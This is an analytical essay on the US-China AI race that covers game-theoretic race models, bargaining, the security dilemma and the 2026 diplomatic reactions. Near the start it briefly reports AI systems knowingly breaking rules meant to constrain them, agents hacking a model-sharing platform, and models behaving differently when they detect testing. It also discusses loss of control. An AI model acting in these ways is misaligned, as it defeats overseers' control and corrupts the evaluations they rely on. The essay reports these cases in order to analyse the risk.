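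Tegmark thinks people are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so he calls the contest a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it. He thinks companies mostly train models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions.

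He also argues that any company claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AGI has strong reason to publish it. The company might lose the race, and it would then be much safer if the winner knew how to control its own system.

A reader replied to Tegmark that several well-known examples of deceptive AI were weak evidence, because the developers had not tried to prevent the deception. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI systems now knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They cite the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They add that the most capable models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently then.

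Katzke and Futerman object that whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its makers' army. And it would give its makers a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to respond, which would also leave the makers very little time to adapt their safety methods. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control. Their objection is powerful against Aschenbrenner, who expects sudden and total superiority, but weaker against Anthropic's picture of a long contest.

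Being able to stop is important even if progress is gradual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as it stays within the range that people know how to handle. Tests can show developers that they are about to leave this range, but this doesn't help if competition keeps them from stopping. A race also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one.

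These objections show that control is less likely for a builder in a hurry, not that it is impossible. People who race therefore cannot assume they will have as much control as they might have had without a race.

### Our side would use the power better

Aschenbrenner supports this premise with the Chinese government's record, including its detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of freedom in Hong Kong, and its mass surveillance and censorship. Anthropic also cites the surveillance, which already uses AI. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right. He wants democracies to win because they allow people to disagree, experiment and correct their mistakes, not simply because "our values are better". A dictator with superintelligence could permanently end that freedom.

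Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a liberal, democratic America would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, but they doubt that America would stay liberal and democratic. If superintelligence gives its country an overwhelming advantage over every other country, it also gives the few people who control it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. An obedient AI would take part in a coup that soldiers might refuse to join. A rushed project would also work in secret, leaving the public and its representatives little time to set limits.

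Rendall and colleagues have the same worry about the present American government that Brockman and Sutskever had about Musk. They warn that an American monopoly could produce dictators at home, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A critic of Amodei in the magazine Current Affairs calls his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. The critic objects to giving AI to the American military under a president who, the critic says, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

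A defender can reply that the premise only requires America to be better than China, not to be wise or kind. America still has competitive elections and independent courts, which might restrain the people in charge of a superintelligence, while China has no comparable checks. That is a good reason to prefer today's American institutions to today's Chinese ones. But nobody designed those institutions to restrain someone with an army of obedient machines. Aschenbrenner himself says the "terrible temptation" to use such power will be hard to resist, and he can only hope that America's constitutional tradition will be strong enough.

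### Trying to be first adds less danger than it removes

Both sides of the debate agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic warns that if China is just behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without sensible safety measures and governments will be reluctant to regulate, so it argues for a bigger lead. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-month lead would leave no time for caution, but that America could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to make its systems safe.

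According to Anthropic, the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's in May 2026. The company believes this lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if the US government acts quickly to stop Chinese companies from getting around its restrictions. Some of these companies smuggle chips, and prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

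Others rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. Chinese companies also use "distillation", training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says they collect these answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. One study Anthropic cites estimates that with tighter controls America would have about 11 times China's computing power for AI.

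Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that weaken its competitors, though this does not make its estimate wrong. Its plan also has an advantage over a sprint, because most of these measures would slow China down without speeding America up, so nobody would build superintelligence sooner because of them. They might make China try harder, but a rush by America could do that too.

A more serious difficulty is that a lead over China does not give any American company a lead over its American rivals. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, a few companies share the frontier, all based in the United States. OpenAI could be two years ahead of every Chinese company and still be afraid to pause for two months because of Google.

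The best evidence of corner-cutting comes from this commercial race. Brundage reports that outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do so. Better testing methods could explain some of the shorter delays, but Brundage argues that they don't explain everything, because companies would then be fixing more of the known problems before release than they are.

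A lead does not guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American companies release ever more capable models while the lead keeps growing. Anthropic describes the extra time as "breathing room" for democracies to set rules, but the scenario does not include a pause. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would care enough about safety to act.

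#### Bargaining from strength

Defenders also think a lead would help America negotiate with China. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead and has more influence. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

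Katzke and Futerman think this is when the risk of war would be greatest. A country that expects its rival to become all-powerful has a strong reason to attack before that happens. If its spies cannot erase the lead by stealing the leader's work, force may be its only remaining option. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand the importance of superintelligence, or did not know how close the leader was to building it. The rival might also hold off if it thought it could still win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

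Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to think war is less likely than this. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and they suspect that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They still take the danger seriously, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Aschenbrenner, too, expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, and he offers his deal partly to prevent a last desperate attack. But China would have to trust the United States to keep a promise not to interfere, even though the United States would soon be able to break it without consequences.

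#### The case for speed

Kreps, by contrast, thinks countries are most likely to blunder into war during the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how capable anyone else's AI is. Similar uncertainty about nuclear weapons contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI, and AGI might then help governments foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

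Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. Governments would need to see how well other countries' models perform in tests and how much computing power they use. But a country trying to be first has reason to hide both, and Kreps acknowledges that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive. So she makes a better case for a fast, open project than for a race. Brundage would object even to an open project if it were fast, because he thinks speed is dangerous by itself.

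#### Does restraint only help the rival?

Many supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Critics of racing think the dangers of a race change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Each country would then want to race only if it expected the other to race.

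A country does better by holding back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is more than one in nine, or about 11%. If that probability is q, the country can expect to score 10q by holding back and 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, by racing. The payoffs are invented, however, and the threshold depends on them. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

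Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which each country scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. They then lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that it would bring total dominance.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but on these numbers a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. If the rival holds back, both choices score 3. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that one country's choice affects the other's. They argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race, while a country that holds back can use agreements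 and threats to stop its rival from racing. They do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

### What a rival's victory is worth

The premises can all be partly true, so someone deciding whether to race has to compare the dangers, which they can do with a simple calculation. Suppose that disaster is worth 0 and that a safe victory, in which one side builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it, is worth 1 if it is ours and some number v if it is the rival's.

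Suppose also that if we do not race, there is a 10% chance of disaster, and otherwise we and the rival are equally likely to win. If we race, the chance of disaster rises to 25%, but we win 80% of the time when disaster is avoided. The possible outcomes are then:

| Outcome | If we do not race | If we race |
|---|---|---|
| Our safe victory | 45% | 60% |
| The rival's safe victory | 45% | 15% |
| Disaster | 10% | 25% |

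To find the value of each choice, we multiply the chance of each outcome by its worth and add the results. Not racing is worth 0.45 + 0.45v, and racing is worth 0.60 + 0.15v. The better choice depends on v:

| Worth of the rival's safe victory (v) | Not racing | Racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.675 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.72 | Not racing |

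Racing lowers the rival's chance of a safe victory by 30 percentage points, and raises our own chance of victory and the chance of disaster by 15 points each. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if we think the rival's victory is worth less than half as much as ours.

If racing raised the chance of disaster to only 20%, it would be the better choice for any v below about 0.66, but if it raised the chance to 30%, v would have to be below about 0.35. Above about 44%, racing would be worse even for someone who thought the rival's victory was as bad as extinction. The calculation also assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, although a rival that sees us racing may take more risks itself.

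Katzke and Futerman give a similar example to show why a self-interested state might race. America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese domination. The example counts these outcomes as equally bad (v is 0), so America chooses the 10% risk. If China were sure to keep control of its system and America considered Chinese domination half as bad as losing control, the two choices would again be equally bad.

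People differ widely about v. In the Cold War some said "Better dead than Red", which puts v at 0 or lower. The physicist Arthur Compton said the opposite during the wartime bomb project, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A reader of Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarian rule is much more likely than an AI catastrophe if nobody acts to prevent it. That would help explain why Amodei wants democracies to be ahead, but how likely a dictatorship is doesn't settle how bad it would be. Someone who thinks a dictatorship might eventually reform, or that most people under it would still have lives worth living, should put v well above 0.

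Group bias probably distorts v more than any other number in the calculation. Researchers can test AI systems to improve their estimates of the danger, and can count chips to judge who is ahead, but nobody can observe what either side would do with a superintelligence until one of them has it. Because v compares the rival's victory with our own, we will set it too low if we think too well of ourselves, too badly of the rival, or both. Most of Tappin and McKay's volunteers overrated their own morality, and few people are likely to be more objective about their country than about themselves.

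The right value of v may still be low. The Chinese government's record is a real reason to put it below 1, and a Chinese official could find reasons to do the same for an American victory. But in the middle of the range, a small error in v can change the decision. With the risks above, an official who puts v at 0.3 should race and one who puts it at 0.7 should not, even if they agree about everything else.

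## How hostility to rivals lowers safety in models of a race

The calculation with v lets only one side decide how much risk to take. In game theory, every side decides, knowing that the others are deciding too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applied this approach to AI in a short model that several later researchers have built on. In the model, teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely, and the risk grows the more they mind losing.

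### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c (its talent, money and computers) and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins by building its AI first.

The outcome then depends only on the winner's precautions. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

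As in the earlier calculation, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at v. Its enmity, e, is 1 − v. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If e is 0.4, a rival's success is worth 0.6 to the team, which makes it 40% as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

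High enmity doesn't require malice, since a team may sincerely believe that its rival would use the AI to oppress people.

### How large a lead is large enough

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by d. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up could then win by choosing a level of safety more than d below the leader's.

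If the leader's safety is s, the runner-up has to go just below s − d to win, so winning is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader unless

s(1 − e) ≥ s − d

This simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the runner-up has nothing to gain by undercutting it, which is d/e, or 1 if d/e is more than 1. For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

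| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (d/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the runner-up could win with a safety of just under 0.6, which is better for it than letting the leader win (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). The same is true at any safety above 0.5, so the leader has to lower its safety to 0.5. The runner-up could then win only with a safety of just under 0.3, and it has no reason to do so because letting the leader win is worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6).

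Both teams would prefer the leader to be completely safe, because the leader's result would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.6. But the runner-up can't credibly promise not to undercut such a leader, because doing so would raise its own result further, to almost 0.8.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) describes a similar problem in a different model, in which players develop a risky technology and then use it to compete. They may choose a dangerous version even if they value winning much less than they fear being wiped out. When each player settles on a definite level of safety, they all choose the same level, even if some care more about the danger than others.

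Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but the inequality above contains only the runner-up's. A leader with no enmity would still cut its safety to 0.2 if the runner-up's were 1. It would not step aside, because the runner-up would win with even fewer precautions. So people in a lagging country who decide that the leading country's victory would be intolerable can make that country less careful, even if their own never catches up.

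A lead at least as large as the runner-up's enmity removes the risk. This supports keeping a careful front runner well ahead, but helping a favourite team catch up can raise the risk. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so the risk is 50%. Adding 0.2 to the leader's capability doubles its lead to 0.4 and removes the risk. If the runner-up gains 0.2 instead, the teams tie, neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. The runner-up would have to gain 0.4 just to bring the risk back to 50%, with the teams' positions reversed.

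### More teams and more information

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 2, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

They compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A company can be in this position even if it knows exactly how many researchers and chips it has, because it may not know how hard AI will be to build. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins become more dangerous, so it loses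 ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

In the other two situations, each team knows only its own capability, or every team knows everyone's. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
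| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Additional teams usually increase the danger. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams would be in a two-team race. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

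Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

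More surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can give teams more reason to cut corners on safety. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' can't tell whether cutting corners would change who wins, so it has little reason to do so. A team that knows it is weak has more reason. But if each team knows only its own capability, a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which is unlikely if capability varies widely. When every team knows every other team's capability, even two very strong teams will cut corners if they are close.

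This pattern reverses in the last row of the table, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less. There, teams that know every team's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams need to reach agreements.

### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which the one with the lower score sometimes wins. Decisiveness is the paper's measure of how much a lead counts. When it is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its score. When it is 6, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 77% of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to d/e.

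Luck usually makes the race safer, because states have less reason to cut corners on safety when doing so may not change who wins. It also affects whether sharing information makes the race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may ease off if they find they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high. In one of their examples, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

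Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate how secrecy can worsen a race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. Believing it was behind, America built quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, but it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing its capabilities. This is one of a few cases they chose to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model. The continued build-up after 1961 also suggests that ignorance was not the only cause.

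In the model, neither more enmity nor more indifference to disaster ever makes the states safer, whatever they know about each other. If one government takes less care because it minds a disaster less, the other lowers its own safety in response. The paper assumes that autocracies are less careful. Someone who accepts this has reason to fear an autocratic rival, but also to expect their own government to become less careful while competing with it.

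Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's AI, not just the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own precautions protect it from only part of the danger. These races are closer to today's AI industry than the 2013 model is, since companies in second and third place also release their AI systems.

### The frustrated runner-up

In the 2013 model, each team makes one choice and cannot change it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that keep learning about a technology and decide in each period whether to use it or wait. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning, but at a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt the two states alike.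 A state that waits long enough can master the technology completely, but its rival may act first.

Stafford and colleagues agree that more enmity never reduces the risk, but in their model a larger lead doesn't always make the race safer. A runner-up that is hopelessly behind gives up, and one that has caught up can use the safer version of the technology. The danger comes from a runner-up that would hate to lose and could still win with the technology it has, but only by using a riskier version. The leader may then take the same gamble to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. When enmity is high and the runner-up is capable, a tie can therefore be safer than one side being ahead.

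So whether a lead is safe depends on whether the rival can still win by taking a reckless risk. An American lead of a year or two could calm the race if it left China's best models unable to compete, but it could make the race more dangerous if those models could still win with their safeguards removed. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity, or discouraging both sides from using the technology, may work better than adjusting the gap, which they don't recommend as a general policy.

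In this model, even safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is above about 20%, they might both avoid using that version until one of them masters the technology. Researchers who reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This is less of a worry when enmity is high, because hostile states may already be using the dangerous version, in which case making it safer reduces the overall risk.

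### Can low safety last?

In his unpublished article *AI races*, Toby Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low safety, because they all have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on part of the problem, such as publishing safety research.

The 2013 model shows how much the teams could gain from an agreement. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0.3 to the runner-up. The teams could instead agree to toss a coin, with the winner building its AI with complete safety and the loser staying out. Each would then have an even chance of getting 1 or 0.6, so the agreement is worth 0.8 to both teams. But if the runner-up loses the toss, it would do better to break the agreement and win with a safety of just under 0.8 than to accept 0.6. So Ord is right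 that the low-safety outcome is wasteful, but the teams can avoid it only if something makes them keep the agreement.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study one such bargain, in which every company promises to give a share of its enormous profits to good causes if it wins. This makes losing less bad, so it works like a reduction in enmity. If each company in the same race promises half its profits to causes it values 80% as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls from 0.4 to about 0.22, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. Both companies are better off despite the donations.

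In a model by Bova and colleagues, companies racing to build transformative AI can promise to donate a large share of any extremely large profits it brings them. The more dangerous the race, the more companies gain from making this promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to enforce its promise.

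Teams in these bargains still assume that somebody will build the AI. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, considers what happens if both sides can pause instead. As in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a side that expects its rival to hold back may do best to hold back too. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make also holding back the best choice. According to the post, this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, so hating the rival can't by itself make a pause unworkable.

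But hostility still matters, because neither side can be sure that the other will pause. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and disaster is again nine times as bad as winning is good. With the post's payoffs, a side whose enmity is 0.2 should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If its enmity is 0.6, that threshold rises to about 71%. People who dread a rival's victory therefore need stronger evidence that the rival will pause, and they may be the least inclined to believe such evidence.

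Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady pace, slower than AI can at full speed. There is no danger as long as the most capable AI stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits.

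The result depends on the rate of disaster the companies would face if they raced. Call the pace of safety knowledge g, as a fraction of full speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The model then has three cases:

- If the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot sustain pacing, because either would gain by racing.
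- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, and each company does what it expects the other to do.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but a permanent race is not, because a company gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival keeps racing.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier.

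β is the nearest thing to enmity in this model, but it has a different effect. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25. If the danger is constant once AI outruns safety knowledge, companies can then sustain pacing at lower levels of risk. The reason is that when each company's progress cancels more of the other's profits, they gain less by racing together. So being badly hurt by a rival's success does not always make cooperation harder. But β measures lost sales, and a company that regarded its rival's victory as a catastrophe would have more than sales to think about.

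In the first case, the companies may race at a level of risk that everyone else would find unacceptable, because they count a disaster only as an end to their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to slow down.

They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, pacing may therefore survive only if companies find out about each other's progress quickly enough. In the 2013 model, by contrast, more information often increased the danger, because teams could use it only to decide how far to cut their precautions. Here, companies can also use it to detect cheating and respond.

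### People playing the race

Human players often behave much as the models predict. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies. Three senior facilitators described the patterns they had seen over nearly 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024.

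In the game, companies usually raced, and they often neglected safety in their own decisions even though they stressed it when talking to governments. Players tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and a single failure was enough to make the outcome bad.

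Good outcomes almost always required coordination, which players found difficult. Last-minute negotiations usually failed. Some players signed agreements to slow down and then continued their research in secret, which is the problem Fudenberg and Koh describe. The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time, and agreed on ways to check that everyone kept their promises.

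Running the games also made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to war, and more accepting of China "winning", especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In the 2013 model's terms, such an agreement lowers enmity by making the rival's victory less terrible.

These sessions are weak evidence about how dangerous a real race would be. The designers built competition and the possibility of disaster into the rules, and the results come from what three people remembered. Players also risked nothing by losing. The sessions are better evidence that people who have just heard about the dangers will still race when the rules reward it.

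### What carries over to the real world

The finding that enmity lowers safety is the most likely to apply to real races. It holds in the 2013 model and in those of Emery-Xu and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues, though these models are too closely related to count as three independent confirmations. The effects of information and of the size of the lead differ between models. Dafoe, a co-author of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has warned that such models are complex and can often produce counter-intuitive results.

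Nobody can measure enmity or a lead on the scales the models use, so a figure such as 80% or 50% is an illustration, not a forecast. How well the 2013 model describes real companies and countries depends mainly on these assumptions:

- **Safety costs speed.** If complete safety slowed a team half as much as the model assumes, a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 0.4 would carry no risk instead of 50%. If precautions also made AI more useful, teams would want them anyway.
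- **Somebody will build the AI.** The teams can't all stop, so the model can't show whether a pause would work.
- **The winner takes everything.** If coming second were nearly as good as coming first, a team would have less to gain by cutting corners.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** If losers can cause one too, a large lead protects people less.
- **Teams choose once.** They can't watch each other, punish cheating or build trust.
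- **Capability is fixed.** In reality, a company that hurries to extend its lead may provoke its rivals to invest more, so that everyone moves faster and the lead stays the same.
- **Everyone agrees about how safe each team is.** Real teams often trust their own precautions more than those of their rivals.

Dropping the last assumption makes the model more worrying. Suppose the runner-up bears the leader no ill will and only wants the AI to be safe, whoever builds it, but believes the leader's precautions are only 60% as likely to work as the leader thinks. Letting the leader win is then worth 0.6s to the runner-up, the same as if its enmity were 0.4. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster to 50% even if the runner-up was wrong about the leader's precautions.

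## How rivals and lawmakers respond

Rival governments can increase each other's enmity, though most models of a race treat it as fixed. When an American official says his country must build superintelligence first because China can't be trusted with it, Chinese officials hear him too, and they have to consider what America would do to China if it won.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one country takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. One country builds missiles to deter an attack. Its neighbour can't be sure of the motive, so it builds missiles too, and the first country takes them as proof that it was right to worry. Both may end up in more danger, even if neither wanted a war.

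The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. Robert Jervis later argued that it is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attacking is easier than defending. Advanced AI seems to meet both conditions. The same data centre can train a model to repair flaws in a country's own power grid or to exploit flaws in a rival's. And if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, waiting to see what a rival does could be disastrous.

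Rivals respond to what leaders say about a build-up as well as to its size. A Chinese official might take huge American data centres for a commercial bet if the companies building them said nothing, but if American leaders say the data centres will give democracies lasting superiority over authoritarian states, he has to plan for American domination. In the earlier calculation, this lowers v, the value he puts on a safe American victory. Racing then looks better to him, so enough speeches about winning could help start the race that American leaders warn about.

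The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that something like this has already happened, and calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Like Katzke and Futerman, it warns of a pre-emptive attack. It adds that the race might lead Beijing to move against Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, when it otherwise would not have. It also notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

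A security dilemma exists only if both sides mainly want to be safe. If one side wants to dominate, the other is right to fear it, and offering reassurance only gives the first side more time.

### From Amodei's essay to Shenzhen

America and China were already arguing over AI when Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that, a few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's commerce ministry responded on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said that distillation was a common practice that American companies also used on Chinese models, and that the accusations were further proof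 that America was pursuing "technological hegemony". It threatened countermeasures if America punished Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold talks on AI.

In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that AI companies slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presents the commerce ministry's "hegemony" remark as a reply to Amodei, but the ministry made it three days before he published. His essay added to an argument that both governments had already begun.

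Responding to the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Global Times also interviewed three Chinese experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found the essay contradictory because Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but also wanted to slow China down and openly hoped to widen America's lead over the next three to five years. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Chinese open-source models compete with Anthropic's. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that when people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they treat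 an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value.

Amodei's two requests are consistent if a larger American lead would make China more willing to bargain, as Anthropic believes. But the offer is unattractive to China, which would have to slow down while it was behind, at the request of people who say they want to keep it there. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked Castillo and Chan "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if America wants China's help with safety while limiting its computing power.

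These reactions are not good evidence that Chinese leaders feel threatened. The Global Times chose its own experts, and a government that wants to end export controls would object to them either way. The reactions are more useful for showing which objections an American proposal will have to address.

American officials cited China as a reason not to slow down. On 8 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

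#### The hotline

The two governments still kept talking. They held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States that September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, during which he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The press compared the channel to a nuclear hotline.

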